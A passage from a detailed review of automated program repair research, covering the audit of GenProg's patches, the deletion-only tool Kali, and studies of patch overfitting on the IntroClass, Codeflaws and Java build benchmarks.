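This is hard to avoid when any change that makes a failing test pass counts as a bug fix. In *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues describe an enlarged version of the benchmark, with 185 bugs. They tested every version of a program with the newest test suite, which includes tests written after that version. An old version will therefore fail the tests for any feature that its developers had not added yet. One such feature, in the BASIC compiler, lets programmers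 write octal numbers with the prefix `&` as well as `&O`. Le Goues and colleagues labelled only 12 of the 185 bugs as feature additions, a much smaller share than Qi and colleagues found, perhaps in part because "additions" leaves out removals like the one in Python.

Some of the genuine bugs were trivial. In one, Python reported an error correctly but gave it the wrong type. Three of the wireshark bugs came from a developer who had left a debugging switch on, so the program printed extra messages.

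If the 36 deliberate changes are left out, 69 bugs remain. GenProg correctly repaired at most one of them.

### Re-running GenProg with better tests

The audit's results could be blamed on weak tests, so Qi and colleagues checked whether GenProg would find correct patches if the tests required them. They repaired the php harness so that it ran the test script properly and reported the true result. They strengthened the 73 weak libtiff scripts to compare the output images, or data about them, with the correct ones, and made the gmp scripts check every part of the output. They also added the new tests that had exposed the plausible but incorrect patches. Then they repeated every GenProg search that had produced an incorrect patch, using the same random seed.

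These searches produced 13 new patches, for one bug in libtiff and one in lighttpd. All 13 passed the improved tests but were wrong. Qi and colleagues wrote one more test for each bug and ran GenProg again, and this time it produced no patches.

Each added test shrank A(T), the set of plausible patches, and after two rounds the searches no longer found any patches in it. Qi and colleagues conclude that with corrected scripts and stronger tests, GenProg patches 2 of the 105 bugs, both correctly. This is some improvement for users, because GenProg no longer returns wrong patches, but it does not repair any more bugs than before. The reason may be that GenProg cannot produce correct patches for the other bugs, or that its search fails to find them. Later work on larger search spaces provides evidence about which explanation is right.

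The result has some limits. The searches reused the earlier seeds, so a different seed might still have led to a patch. The extra tests were also unusually well targeted, because the people who wrote them had already studied the wrong patches. Developers using GenProg would have to study each wrong patch and write tests against it in the same way, and they would still have no repair afterward.

Even the strengthened libtiff scripts were not a complete check. They compared only selected parts of each image file, because some parts change from run to run without affecting the picture. Qi and colleagues say that in practice this was enough to reject GenProg's incorrect patches. It was not enough for Kali, their own tool that only deletes code. They had to inspect the outputs by hand, and they rejected 7 libtiff patches that had passed the scripts, which left 5.

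### The first eleven repairs

The 2012 benchmark was not the only evidence for GenProg. The two papers from 2009 had reported patches for all 11 programs tried, and Qi and colleagues found that 9 of those patches were incorrect. The fuller version of the study, which Qi submitted as a master's thesis, describes what each of the nine does:

| Program | Behaviour with GenProg's patch |
|---|---|
| uniq (removes repeated lines) | treats every input file as empty |
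| look-u (dictionary lookup) | mistakes an option such as `-d` for the name of the input file, and exits if there is no such file |
| look-s (another version of the same tool) | exits without printing anything |
| units (converts units) | clears its table of units whenever it reads a unit it doesn't recognise |
| deroff (strips formatting codes) | skips the rest of the line after certain codes |
| nullhttpd (web server) | answers every POST request with an error |
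| indent (formats C code) | often exits at an opening brace, losing the rest of the file |
| flex (generates text scanners) | fails to read its input and prints false error messages |
| atris (Tetris game) | looks for the player's settings under an uninitialised file name |

Here too, the tests for uniq, look-u and look-s checked only the exit code and never compared the program's output with the correct output. The same was true of the failing tests for deroff and indent. Comparing outputs would have made no difference for look-s, because the correct output for every test was empty, so a program that always prints nothing would still have passed.

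The original bug in units was a buffer overflow that occurred when the user typed too long a line. The patch leaves the overflow in place, so the program can still crash. For indent, the GenProg researchers had inspected the patch and reported that its side effect was losing one style of comment. Qi and colleagues never saw the patched program mishandle a comment, but they saw it cut files short. So even when the researchers inspected a patch and acknowledged damage, they could still be wrong about what the damage was.

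The two correct patches were for the small programs that the 2009 papers used as examples, one that computes the greatest common divisor and the Zune calendar code. Both programs are under 30 lines long.

### Reception and limits

In the abstract of the study's first version, released in February 2015, Qi and colleagues attributed the implausible patches to "experimental error". In the May version, they instead blamed errors in the patch evaluation infrastructure. The later wording is more precise and fairer to the GenProg researchers, who had apparently taken over the libtiff scripts rather than written them.

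The GenProg researchers seem to have taken the criticism seriously. Weimer commented on an early draft, and Le Goues and colleagues thank Rinard in their benchmark paper for finding and correcting problems with the bugs. Their new rules for the benchmark require that no program can pass a test through plainly degenerate behaviour, such as crashing as soon as it starts, and that the result for one patch does not depend on which patches the harness tested before it.

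However, the fixes to the benchmark were incomplete. When Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the new php harness no longer counted a crash as a pass, but it still ran the tests on the patched interpreter, and the libtiff scripts still checked only exit codes. Le Goues and colleagues kept php's own test framework out of respect for its developers' design, and tried to work around the difficulties. They also published baseline results for comparing new tools, in which GenProg, AE and their own version of RSRepair each "repaired" 17 of 24 libtiff bugs, the same number that GenProg had reported in 2012. They did not examine the patches, and they warn that passing the tests does not settle a patch's quality. But anyone who took the baseline at face value would have compared a new tool with an inflated number.

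Qi and colleagues mention two limits of their study. They examined only five RSRepair patches per bug, although a first look at the others turned up nothing new. Their results might not carry over to other programs, bugs and test suites, and they would expect fewer bad patches to pass tests that exercised the faulty features more thoroughly. However, the GenProg researchers had chosen the bugs specifically to have a large and unbiased set.

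Qi and colleagues do not list their interest in the outcome as a limit. Two of them, Long and Rinard, were developing SPR and Prophet, rival tools that they evaluated on the same 105 bugs, and the paper cites the results of both as signs of progress. This is a reason to read the paper's wider judgements with some care, but it matters less for the counts, because the patches were already public and the group released its new tests and analysis of each patch.

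The paper appeared at the International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA) in July 2015 and received the symposium's award for most influential paper ten years later. According to Qi and colleagues' abstract for the award talk in June 2025, they first wrote a paper for a different conference to introduce a new repair algorithm, and reviewers' comments led them to turn it into a study of plausible and correct patches.

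## 2015: Why deleting code passes tests, and what it breaks

Nearly all the patches that did pass the tests remove part of the program. Qi and colleagues read each plausible patch and checked whether it had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or as inserting one `return` or `exit`. This was true of 163 of the 181 patches (90%): 104 of GenProg's 110, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27.

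The deletion was easy to miss because GenProg's patches often contain several edits, which hide how simple the overall effect is. The tools also work on preprocessed code, which is longer and harder to read than what the developers wrote. When GenProg removed a 25-line `if` statement from Python, the patch was 52 lines long. AE looks for equivalent patches, but it relies on fairly shallow signs, such as identical text or code that never runs, and the AE paper doesn't mention deletion as a pattern.

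The 163 patches include nearly all the correct ones. Every correct patch from GenProg and RSRepair is a deletion, and so are two of AE's three. AE's third, a patch for splitting web addresses, is the only correct patch from the three tools that adds something to the program. In his 2014 essay, Monperrus saw hints that GenProg worked best on defensive code against memory errors. Qi and colleagues reply that it works best on bugs that one deletion can fix.

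### Why deletion passes

Often, the failing test is the only one that uses a particular feature, so a patch that removes the feature makes the failure disappear without affecting any other test.

This can be put more exactly. Write R(t) for the set of statements that test t executes, and suppose that no passing test executes statement s:

s ∉ R(t) for every passing test t.

If the program is deterministic, deleting s doesn't change how any of the passing tests run, so they all still pass. The patch is then plausible if the failing test also passes.

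Fault localisation leads the tools to such statements because it favours code that only the failing test reaches. Le Goues and colleagues give this explanation for the nullhttpd patch that disabled POST requests when no passing test used them. A passing POST test rules out the deletion and also lowers the weight of the code it reaches.

A patch must also make the failing test pass, and deleting code is often enough. In many bugs, the program does something it shouldn't, such as rejecting a valid input or crashing, and removing the code responsible removes the symptom. Deletion is much less likely to help if the test requires a result that the program doesn't yet compute.

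GenProg can also delete functionality in many ways. It can remove a statement, overwrite it with a harmless one, or insert a `return` copied from elsewhere, which skips the code after it. A correct addition needs the right code in the right place, and GenProg can only use code that the program already contains.

### Kali, a tool that only deletes

If deletion explains most of what these tools achieved, a tool that can do nothing else should perform about as well. Qi and colleagues built one, called Kali, with three kinds of edit:

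- It forces a branch by replacing the condition of an `if` with true or false.
- It inserts a `return` before a statement. In a function that returns a pointer, the inserted line returns a null pointer. In a function that returns an integer, Kali makes two patches, one returning 0 and the other −1.
- It removes a statement, along with everything nested inside it.

Kali first ranks the program's statements, by much the same criteria as SPR and Prophet. It records r(s, t), a counter value that shows how late in test t the program last executed statement s. The value is 0 if the test never reaches s. As Qi and colleagues explain in the fuller version of the study, Kali computes three scores from these records:

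a(s) = number of failing tests that execute s

b(s) = number of passing tests that do not execute s

c(s) = sum of r(s, t) over the failing tests

It sorts the statements by a, then b, then c, with the highest scores first, and keeps the top 500, whichever file they are in. GenProg, and presumably RSRepair and AE, needed a developer to specify which file to patch.

Kali's search is deterministic. It tries all the changes to conditions, then all the inserted returns, then all the removals, following the ranking within each of these three tiers. It runs the failing tests on each candidate before the passing ones, and drops the candidate at the first wrong output.

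The cash machine function `withdraw` has one condition, `amount >= balance`. Forcing it to true makes the function always return the old balance, so the failing test still fails. Forcing it to false gives the deletion patch, which passes all three tests and allows overdrafts. Kali would therefore accept a wrong patch by its second attempt. It could never produce the correct patch, because none of its edits can turn `>=` into `>`.

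On the 105 benchmark bugs, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for 3, the same numbers as AE and more than GenProg's 18 and 2. Kali's search spaces contained fewer than 1,700 patches per bug, while the earlier tools' appear to have contained tens of thousands. Kali typically found a patch in tens of minutes and always took less than seven hours to try every patch.

The comparison with GenProg is not quite even, because Kali ran with the repaired test scripts while GenProg's original searches used the faulty ones. Those searches may have stopped at a bad patch before reaching a plausible one. But when Qi and colleagues reran them with the repaired scripts, GenProg did not find plausible patches for any additional bugs. The faulty scripts therefore probably don't explain Kali's lead, at least for these bugs and random seeds.

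Kali is more useful as a baseline than as a repair tool. It has almost no ability to write code, but it can make the tests pass for a quarter of the bugs in this benchmark, so a similar score from a more elaborate tool is weak evidence that the tool can repair programs. Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali or the other three tools for producing correct patches.

### When the correct fix is a deletion

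All four tools correctly patched a bug in php's function `substr_compare`, which compares part of one string with another. In the code below, `s1_len` is the length of the first string, `offset` is the position where the comparison starts, and `len` is the largest number of characters to compare:

```
if (len > s1_len - offset) {
    len = s1_len - offset;
}
cmp_len = (uint) (len ? len : MAX(s2_len, (s1_len - offset)));
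```

The `if` statement reduces `len` to the number of characters left in the first string. If a program compares "abc" with "abcd" over at most 10 characters, the code reduces `len` from 10 to 3, and the first three characters of the two strings are the same.

The developers removed the `if` statement, which Qi and colleagues describe as an obsolete check. GenProg, RSRepair and AE removed it too. Kali changed the condition to `len > s1_len - offset && !1`, which is always false because `!1` is false, so the program behaves as if the statement were gone. (One sentence in the paper names a different php bug here, but the results table and the code listing in the fuller version both show this one.)

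Kali's second correct patch removes Python's support for two-digit years, as the developers had done. The third fixes another php bug, in code that joins buffered text to new output. When the buffer was empty, the faulty version lost the new output. Kali forced the program to join the two every time, which works because joining an empty buffer to the output leaves the output unchanged. The developers instead rewrote the branch for an empty buffer, with the same effect.

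Deleting a check passed the tests in both `substr_compare` and libtiff, an image library. The check in `substr_compare` was obsolete, but the one in libtiff was a safeguard, so someone had to know what each check was for to tell which deletion was correct.

### What the wrong deletions broke

The libtiff check guarded against integer overflow. An unsigned 32-bit integer can't hold numbers above 4,294,967,295 and starts again from zero past that limit. A program that needs 4 bytes for each of 1,073,741,825 items therefore calculates that it needs 4 bytes in total. If it reserves only 4 bytes and then writes all the items, it overwrites whatever is stored after those bytes.

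Because of a mistake by the developers, this check rejected valid input in one of the tests. No test contained input that the check should reject. The tools' patches removed the check altogether. According to Qi and colleagues, this in effect brought back CVE-2006-2025, a published vulnerability from an earlier version of libtiff that lets a remote attacker run code of their choice.

A bug in fbc, the BASIC compiler, follows the same pattern. A check against buffer overflow was too strict, and the patches removed it, which made the overflow possible. Kali had found the right place to make a change, since the developers' fix corrected the same condition that Kali disabled.

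Other deletions removed ordinary features. After one patch, gzip could decompress only empty files. Its suite had only 12 tests, and apparently none decompressed an ordinary file. Qi and colleagues found similar damage in php and in lighttpd, a web server. Each time, a test exposed one case that a feature handled badly, but no test used the feature normally.

Patches also often removed initialisation, the code that gives a variable its first value. The program then reads whatever is already in memory, so it may pass the tests on one machine and fail the same tests on another. AE's patch for the fbc bug has this fault.

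Two patches, for wireshark and php, dealt with memory errors by removing the code that frees memory. The program can no longer misuse memory it has already freed, but it usually leaks memory instead. Qi and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about the leaks, because human developers often work around difficult memory bugs in the same way and the program may never run out of memory. This is reasonable for a tool that runs for a few seconds, but riskier for a server that runs for months.

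They also see some benefit in a patch for lighttpd, which refused to start if its configuration file contained an unknown setting. The patch removed the check, so the server starts anyway. They compare this to the common practice of disabling assertions (internal checks that stop a program when something is wrong) in released software. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the check also catches spelling mistakes. If an administrator misspells a setting that restricts access, the server probably shouldn't start.

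### Wrong deletions as clues for developers

Even a wrong deletion might show a developer where to look. Qi and colleagues compared Kali's patches with the developers' fixes for the 24 bugs that Kali patched only incorrectly:

| Where Kali's patch was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| On a line that the developers also changed | 13 |
| In the same function, 10 to 119 lines away | 5 |
| In a different function, but connected to the fix | 5 |
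| Not informative (the lighttpd configuration bug) | 1 |

They add that such a patch shows which behaviour has to change for the failing test to pass, and that it often resembles the real fix. For example, Kali may delete code that the developers' fix runs only under certain conditions.

This is good evidence that Kali's ranking works on these bugs, but it doesn't show that developers work faster or better with the patches. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a look back at GenProg by four of its creators, cites a 2024 study in which correct suggestions from a repair tool greatly improved people's odds of fixing a bug, compared with having only the tests. Overfitting suggestions reduced the odds by a smaller amount. A tool whose patches are nearly all wrong may therefore do more harm than good if developers take the patches as proposed fixes.

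The locations were also less accurate in a larger study of Java programs, *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, by Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020). They ran jKali, a Java version of Kali, on failed builds from a public collection. A build automatically compiles and tests a project, usually after a developer changes the code. The collection contained 14,132 failed builds from 1,609 open-source projects, recorded between February 2017 and September 2018.

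They selected the 4,105 builds in which exactly one test had failed or crashed, so that a single patch had a fair chance of fixing the problem. In March 2020 they ran these builds again and discarded 2,187: 635 no longer built, 393 now passed every test, 75 timed out and 1,084 had several failing tests. For each of the remaining 1,918 builds, they had jKali search for every deletion that passed the tests, instead of stopping at the first.

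jKali found such a patch for 52 of the 1,918 builds, or 2.7%. The rates were similar for tests that failed on a wrong result (28 of 949) and tests that crashed (24 of 969). Kali's rate on the C benchmark was 26%. Ginelli and colleagues think that earlier studies overestimated how often deletion passes because their sets of bugs were small and selective. Deletion may well be a less common way to pass tests than the 2015 results suggest, but the patches that did pass were no more reliable. Only 2 of the 52 builds had a correct one.

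The researchers also worked out why each build had a patch that passed:

| Reason | Builds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The patch is correct | 2 | It removes an assignment that the developer also removed |
| The tests are too weak | 24 | The program no longer sets the headers of a web request, but the test checks only the status code of the reply |
| A test is wrong | 9 | A developer made the program trim its output but didn't update the test, and the patch undoes the change |
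| The patch causes the test to skip its check | 6 | The test checks a record's priority only if it has one, and the patch stops the program from setting it |
| The test fails only some of the time | 11 | The patch forces the program to write log messages, and the test happens to pass |

Qi and colleagues' explanation fits only the 24 weak suites. In the nine builds with a wrong test, the test's expected output is incorrect, so a correct program would fail. For the 11 unreliable tests, running the failing test several times before accepting a patch would remove many of the false successes.

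The developers had fixed the program itself in 14 of the 52 builds. In 8 of these, jKali's patch was in a different place from the developers' fix. In 4 it partly overlapped with their fix, and the other 2 were the builds with correct patches. Six of the 14 fixes removed or reversed an earlier change, so jKali usually removed the wrong code even when the right fix was to remove something.

Ginelli and colleagues recommend using these patches as hints about the cause of a failure, and especially about the tests, rather than to find the exact lines to change. This seems sensible, since developers fixed 19 of the 52 builds by changing the test code or its data. If a deletion passes, the tests are worth checking before the program.

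### Deleting on purpose

The GenProg researchers accept some deletions as repairs. In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues argue that comparing every patch with the developers' fix is probably too strict, because any bug can be fixed in endless ways. Their example is the openldap patch that limits the server to 127 tags. The developers kept the loop that this patch deletes and only removed some unnecessary assertion failures from it. Le Goues and colleagues say the two versions behave identically in practice, because openldap defines far fewer than 127 tags.

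The researchers are right that a patch can differ from the developers' and still be good enough. But judging the openldap patch good enough requires knowing how many tags openldap defines, which GenProg's tests did not establish. If a later version used a tag above 127, the deletion could become a bug without any existing test failing. The researchers also say they chose such cases because they found them illustrative, so openldap doesn't show how often a deletion is harmless.

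Their other example is a 2012 experiment in which an intrusion detector monitors a web server and calls GenProg when it detects a suspicious request. The system then installs the patch without human approval. One of the patches tested was the php one that disables single-character replacement in `str_replace`. Le Goues and colleagues replayed 12,375 real requests to a room-booking application at the University of Virginia, and counted a reply as correct only if it was unchanged, bit for bit, and arrived in time. The share of requests lost because of the patch was not statistically different from zero.

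This result is surprising because the application calls `str_replace` in 28 places, but 11 of those calls replace longer pieces of text, which the patch doesn't affect. Many of the others rarely run, or replace characters such as underscores that often aren't there. A few, however, protected the database against malicious input. The patch disabled that protection, and the application stayed safe only because it also used a second function for the same purpose. Without the second function, a patch that closed one security hole could have opened another.

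The requests came from one application on one day, so the result is weak evidence about other programs that use php. The researchers also sent 100,000 randomly generated requests to each patched server and found no new failures. They already knew that the php patch had disabled a feature, so this test was evidently not sensitive to that kind of damage.

The researchers also tried GenProg on harmless requests that the detector had rated as relatively unusual, to see what would happen after a false alarm. In one case, although there was no bug to fix, GenProg's "repair" removed a line from the server's reply that tells browsers not to store the page. The researchers judged that this would rarely matter, because another line still marked the page as out of date.

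Le Goues and colleagues conclude in 2025 that deleting functionality may sometimes be acceptable, such as when a vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available. They made a similar argument in 2012 for disabling POST requests in nullhttpd, which they called safer than the common practice of switching a server to read-only mode during an attack. The argument is reasonable for patches like these, because removing the feature also removes a way to attack the server.

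It doesn't cover the patches for libtiff and fbc, which removed a safeguard and left the risky code running. A system that installs patches automatically would need a way to distinguish the two cases, but both passed the tests in these examples.

One safer option is to skip code only when something is wrong. Qi and colleagues discuss ClearView, which monitors a program during normal use and learns which conditions always hold. When an attack breaks one of these conditions, ClearView patches the running program to restore the condition or leave the function early. Three of its patches for the Firefox browser return early only if a particular condition is met.

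A team of hired attackers tested ClearView on 10 Firefox vulnerabilities. It patched 7 during the exercise and 2 more later, after its developers changed a setting and gave it more examples of normal use. With each of the 9 patches, Firefox survived the attack and still displayed all 57 ordinary web pages the attackers had prepared as a check. Qi and colleagues judge at least 4 of the 9 to be correct, although ClearView was designed only to keep the program running.

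## 2015: Measuring overfitting with tests the tool never saw

Qi and colleagues had to study each patch and write a new test to expose its fault, which is slow and depends on human judgement. In the same year, Smith and colleagues published an automatic measure, the number of held-out tests each patch passed. This let them run tens of thousands of repairs and vary the conditions to find out what makes patches better or worse.

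Smith and colleagues recommend that at least some held-out tests run the same code as the tests that expose the bug. A study of another tool, relifix, had checked patches only with tests that never run the repaired lines, so it ignored the behaviour that a patch is most likely to break. Ideally, each program would have two independent, thorough test suites. Smith and colleagues didn't expect to find this in large programs, so they used programs written as homework.

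### The IntroClass experiment

The programs come from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis, with about 200 students. Students could submit each assignment as often as they liked before the deadline. After each submission, an automatic grader told them how many tests their program had passed, but not what the tests were. The benchmark, IntroClass, contains 998 submissions that passed some tests and failed others.

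| Assignment | Task | Instructor's tests | Generated tests | Programs failing an instructor's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| checksum | compute the checksum of a string | 6 | 10 | 29 |
| digits | list the digits of a number | 6 | 10 | 91 |
| grade | turn a score into a grade | 9 | 9 | 226 |
| median | find the median of three numbers | 7 | 6 | 168 |
| smallest | find the smallest of four numbers | 8 | 8 | 155 |
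| syllables | count syllables | 6 | 10 | 109 |
| Total | | 42 | 53 | 778 |

The instructor wrote the first suite from the assignment text, dividing the possible inputs into groups that a program should treat alike and choosing one input from each. The second suite came mostly from KLEE, a tool that runs a program on symbols instead of actual values to work out which inputs lead down which path. Smith and colleagues ran KLEE on the instructor's solution to generate tests that together cover every branch, and added a few by hand where KLEE fell short.

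They then ran every buggy program on every test. Of the 8,884 failures, only 76 were segmentation faults and 8,469 (95%) were wrong outputs, which an oracle that detects only crashes would have missed.

The two repair tools were GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, later called RSRepair. For each of the 778 programs that failed an instructor's test, the tools received 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the instructor's tests, always with about the same ratio of passing to failing tests. With 20 random seeds for each combination, each tool made 62,240 repair attempts (778 × 4 × 20). The patches were then evaluated on the generated tests.

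| | GenProg | TrpAutoRepair |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a patch | 25.9% | 31.1% |
| Programs with at least one patch | 466 (59.9%) | 444 (57.1%) |
| Held-out tests passed by the median patch | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Held-out tests passed on average | 68.7% | 72.1% |

If the median patch passes 75% of the held-out tests, at least half of the patches fail one or more of them and therefore overfit. AE did worse, patching 35.7% of the programs, with a median patch that passed only half of the held-out tests.

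These are tiny programs by beginners, so the results may not carry over to large ones. With only 6 to 10 generated tests per assignment, a single test changes a patch's score by 10 to 17 percentage points, and a patch can easily pass them all and still be wrong. A 20-line program also gives GenProg little code to copy from, but when Smith and colleagues gave the tools more code, this neither raised the repair rate nor reduced overfitting.

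### When repair makes a program worse

The unpatched programs already passed some of the held-out tests, so a score of 75% does not by itself show how much a patch helped. Smith and colleagues therefore also measured how much each patch changed the score.

For TrpAutoRepair, the change got worse as the quality of the original program rose. When a program already passed most of the instructor's tests, the patch tended to break more held-out tests than it fixed. GenProg's trend ran slightly the other way. Its patches broke more than they fixed in programs that passed less than 75% of the tests used for repair, and gained almost nothing in better ones. (Smith and colleagues conclude that both tools do more good than harm in programs that fail many tests, but this doesn't fit GenProg's trend.)

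Part of TrpAutoRepair's decline may be because a program that already passes nine of ten held-out tests can improve on only one but can break nine. But most software that people rely on is in this position, since it mostly works. Smith and colleagues suggest that automated repair may be most useful early in development, although they admit that test suites are weakest then and the tools are least likely to find a patch.

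Giving the tools more of the instructor's tests led to better patches. The effect was statistically significant for both tools (p < 0.001) but, like the other trends in the study, it was not large, so the size of the test suite is a weak predictor of any one patch's quality.

The origin of the tests mattered much more. When Smith and colleagues swapped the suites, using the generated tests to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to evaluate it, the patches from both tools did far worse. Although the generated tests take every branch of a correct solution, the student's program has different branches, and one input per branch can leave a lot of behaviour unchecked.

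### The median of three numbers

One student submitted this function (with different variable names), which should return the median of three numbers:

```
1   int med(int a, int b, int c) {
2       if (a == b || a == c ||
3           (b < a && a < c) || (c < a && a < b))
4           return a;
5       if (b == c ||
6           (a < b && b < c) || (c < b && b < a))
7           return b;
8       if (a < c && c < b)
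9           return c;
10  }
```

Line 8 handles the case where `c` is the median and `a` is smaller than `b`, but the student forgot the case where `a` is larger. For `med(8, 2, 6)`, none of the conditions is true, so the function ends without returning a value. The program fails this test, which the instructor wrote, and the similar generated test `med(2, 0, 1)`. It passes the other six instructor tests and the other five generated tests.

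With the generated tests as its validation suite, GenProg produced this patch:

```
1   int med(int a, int b, int c) {
2       if (a == b || a == c || (c < a && a < b))
3           return a;
4       if (b < a)
5           return c;
6       if (b == c ||
7           (a < b && b < c) || (c < b && b < a))
8           return b;
9       if (a < c && c < b)
10          return c;
11  }
```

(GenProg can't edit conditions directly. Its preprocessing presumably split the long condition into nested `if` statements, whose parts it could then replace.)

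The patch takes away one of the cases in which the function returned `a`. Instead, whenever `b` is less than `a` and line 2 has not already returned, the function returns `c`. This is right for `med(2, 0, 1)`, and the patched program passes all six generated tests. But it passes only five of the instructor's seven. It now handles `med(8, 2, 6)` correctly and fails two tests that the student's program passed:

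- `med(6, 2, 8)` should return 6. On line 2, 6 equals neither 2 nor 8, and 8 is not less than 6, so the function moves on. On line 4, 2 is less than 6, so it returns `c`, which is 8. The student's program returned 6 because line 3 checked whether `a` was between `b` and `c`.
- `med(8, 6, 2)` should also return 6. On line 2, 8 equals neither of the others, and although 2 is less than 8, 8 is not less than 6. On line 4, 6 is less than 8, so the function returns `c`, which is 2. The correct check is still there on line 7, but the function never reaches it.

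Three different numbers can come in six orders, and the table shows which of them each suite covers.

| Order | Instructor's test | Generated test | Student's program | GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a < b < c | `(2, 6, 8)` | `(0, 2, 3)` | right | right |
| a < c < b | `(2, 8, 6)` | `(0, 2, 1)` | right | right |
| b < a < c | `(6, 2, 8)` | none | right | wrong |
| c < a < b | `(6, 8, 2)` | none | right | right |
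| b < c < a | `(8, 2, 6)` | `(2, 0, 1)` | no value | right |
| c < b < a | `(8, 6, 2)` | none | right | wrong |
| Some numbers equal | `(9, 9, 9)` | `(0, 0, 0)`, `(0, 0, 1)`, `(0, 1, 0)` | right | right |

The patch fixes the program for one input order and breaks it for two others. The generated suite can't detect this because half of its tests contain equal numbers and the rest cover only three of the six possible orders.

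With the same tests but a different random seed, GenProg found a patch that is correct for every input. Both patches pass all the generated tests. The new one keeps the student's conditions and adds `else return c;` at the end. Smith and colleagues call it reasonable apart from the student's equality checks, which they consider incorrect, though the checks are right because when two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. If the function gets past line 7, all three numbers are different and neither `a` nor `b` is the median, so `c` must be.

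### Comparison with students

Each buggy program in IntroClass comes with a human fix, the student's own final submission. Smith and colleagues ran these fixes on the generated tests and found that students also overfit. The difference between the students and either tool was not statistically significant, though the quality of the students' fixes varied more. In an earlier technical report, based on 956 programs, they had claimed that students overfit more than the tools did when the tools used the instructor's tests. They didn't repeat this claim in the published paper.

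The comparison is less favorable to the tools than it seems. The students were beginners, and they never saw the instructor's tests, so they could hardly have tailored their code to particular inputs. Their remaining failures were probably ordinary mistakes that the instructor's tests missed.

### Smaller patches and majority votes

The GenProg researchers had argued that minimising a patch reduces overfitting, since a small change has less room for code that treats the tested inputs specially. Smith and colleagues compared GenProg's patches before and after minimisation and found no significant difference in how many tests they passed. TrpAutoRepair also overfits, even though it makes only one edit per patch, and a change that small can still delete a safety check.

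Smith and colleagues also tried combining patches. If different seeds lead to patches with different faults, a majority vote might cancel the faults out. For each program and set of tests with at least three patches, they built a program that runs all the patched versions and returns the most common output, breaking ties at random. With GenProg's patches, this was no better than using a single patch. With TrpAutoRepair's, it helped only when the generated tests had guided the repair, and the gain was negligible. Smith and colleagues think the better patches were too similar for voting to help.

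### Overfitting in constraint-based repair

GenProg and TrpAutoRepair make changes more or less at random. A tool that calculates its patches might overfit less, and Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, using Angelix, then a leading constraint-based tool, and its predecessor SemFix.

Angelix picks an expression that is likely to be wrong, such as the condition of an `if` statement, and treats its value as unknown. It runs a test and works out what the value must be for the test to pass. A synthesis engine then builds an expression that has the required value in each test, and Angelix checks the result against the whole suite.

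Many expressions can fit the same few examples. If x is 1, y is 2 and the result must be 1, the engine can choose `y - x` or `x`. Angelix prefers the expression closest to the original code, which is sensible but can still be wrong. In another student's median program, a quarter of the instructor's tests required only that two conditions be false for the input (6, 2, 8), and Angelix's patch failed on (8, 2, 6). Half of the tests also required the second condition to be true for (8, 2, 6), and with these Angelix found a patch that passed every held-out test.

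Le and colleagues used 225 IntroClass programs, giving the tools the instructor's tests for repair and holding out the generated tests. They also used 651 programs from Codeflaws, a collection of faulty entries to the Codeforces programming contests. For these, they gave the tools the tests that contestants can see (about 3 per program) and judged the patches with the organisers' private tests (about 40 per program). They tried Angelix's own engine and two others, CVC4 and Enumerative.

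| Tool | Patches, student programs | Overfitting | Patches, contest programs | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 81 | 61 (75%) | 81 | 44 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 71 | 57 (80%) | 91 | 76 (84%) |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 59 | 48 (81%) | 92 | 80 (87%) |
| SemFix | 99 | 86 (87%) | 56 | 38 (68%) |

These percentages are shares of patches, so they aren't comparable with GenProg's 75%, which is the share of held-out tests that its median patch passed. Most patches from constraint-based tools overfit too, even though the researchers chose contest bugs that suit them. CVC4 and Enumerative may have done worse than Angelix's own engine because they ignore the original expression.

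Le and colleagues concluded that these tools depend less on the size of the test suite than GenProg does. On the student programs, this holds for three of the four tools, but Angelix's overfitting rate fell from 84% with a quarter of the tests to 81%, 79% and then 75% with all of them. (The paper's text gives 94% for half of the tests, but its counts, 60 out of 74, give 81%.) On the contest programs, Angelix's rate fell from 88% to 54%.

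The origin of the tests also affected some tools more than others. When the generated tests guided the repair, Angelix and SemFix overfit about as often as before, but the overfitting rate for CVC4 and Enumerative rose to about 95%.

Voting among different engines worked slightly better than voting among different seeds had. On nine bugs from real Java projects, a majority vote among the three engines chose a patch equivalent to the developers' fix for seven, compared with six for the best single engine. One of the two failures occurred because two engines had produced the same incorrect patch. Nine bugs are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

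### Checking patches against formal specifications

*An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria* (Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues, 2017) replaced the held-out tests with formal specifications to catch faults that such tests miss. The specification for each IntroClass assignment states what must be true before and after the function runs. The researchers translated the patches into C# and ran Pex, which explores a program's paths in search of inputs that violate the specification.

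| Tool | Faulty programs | Patches | No violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 1,143 | 281 | 18 |
| Angelix | 232 | 81 | 17 |
| Nopol (repairs conditions in Java) | 297 | 29 | 6 |

Only 6% of GenProg's patches survived, compared with about 21% of Angelix's and Nopol's. Eight of GenProg's 18 only corrected text that the program reads or prints. These counts may be too high, because Pex explores paths only up to a limit and can miss faults. A fourth tool, AutoFix, which generates its own tests from contracts, produced only a few patches, none of them correct.

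The suites in this experiment had 95 tests across the six assignments, the same number as the instructor's and the generated suites combined, so the tools apparently had the tests that Smith and colleagues had held out. Most of the tools' patches were still wrong.

Zemín and colleagues then added far more tests. For the median assignment, they used all 125 combinations of three integers from −2 to 2, and then all 1,000 combinations from −5 to 4. They made similar sets for the other assignments and took the expected outputs from correct solutions.

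With the smaller sets, Nopol's patches fell from 29 to 8, and the 6 correct ones remained. GenProg reached the one-hour time limit on each of the 1,143 programs. Angelix improved the most, producing 28 patches instead of 81, of which 23 were correct, compared with 17 before. On the `smallest` assignment, it went from 31 patches, all wrong, to 9, all correct. With the larger sets, Angelix timed out on more than half of the programs and found just one correct patch.

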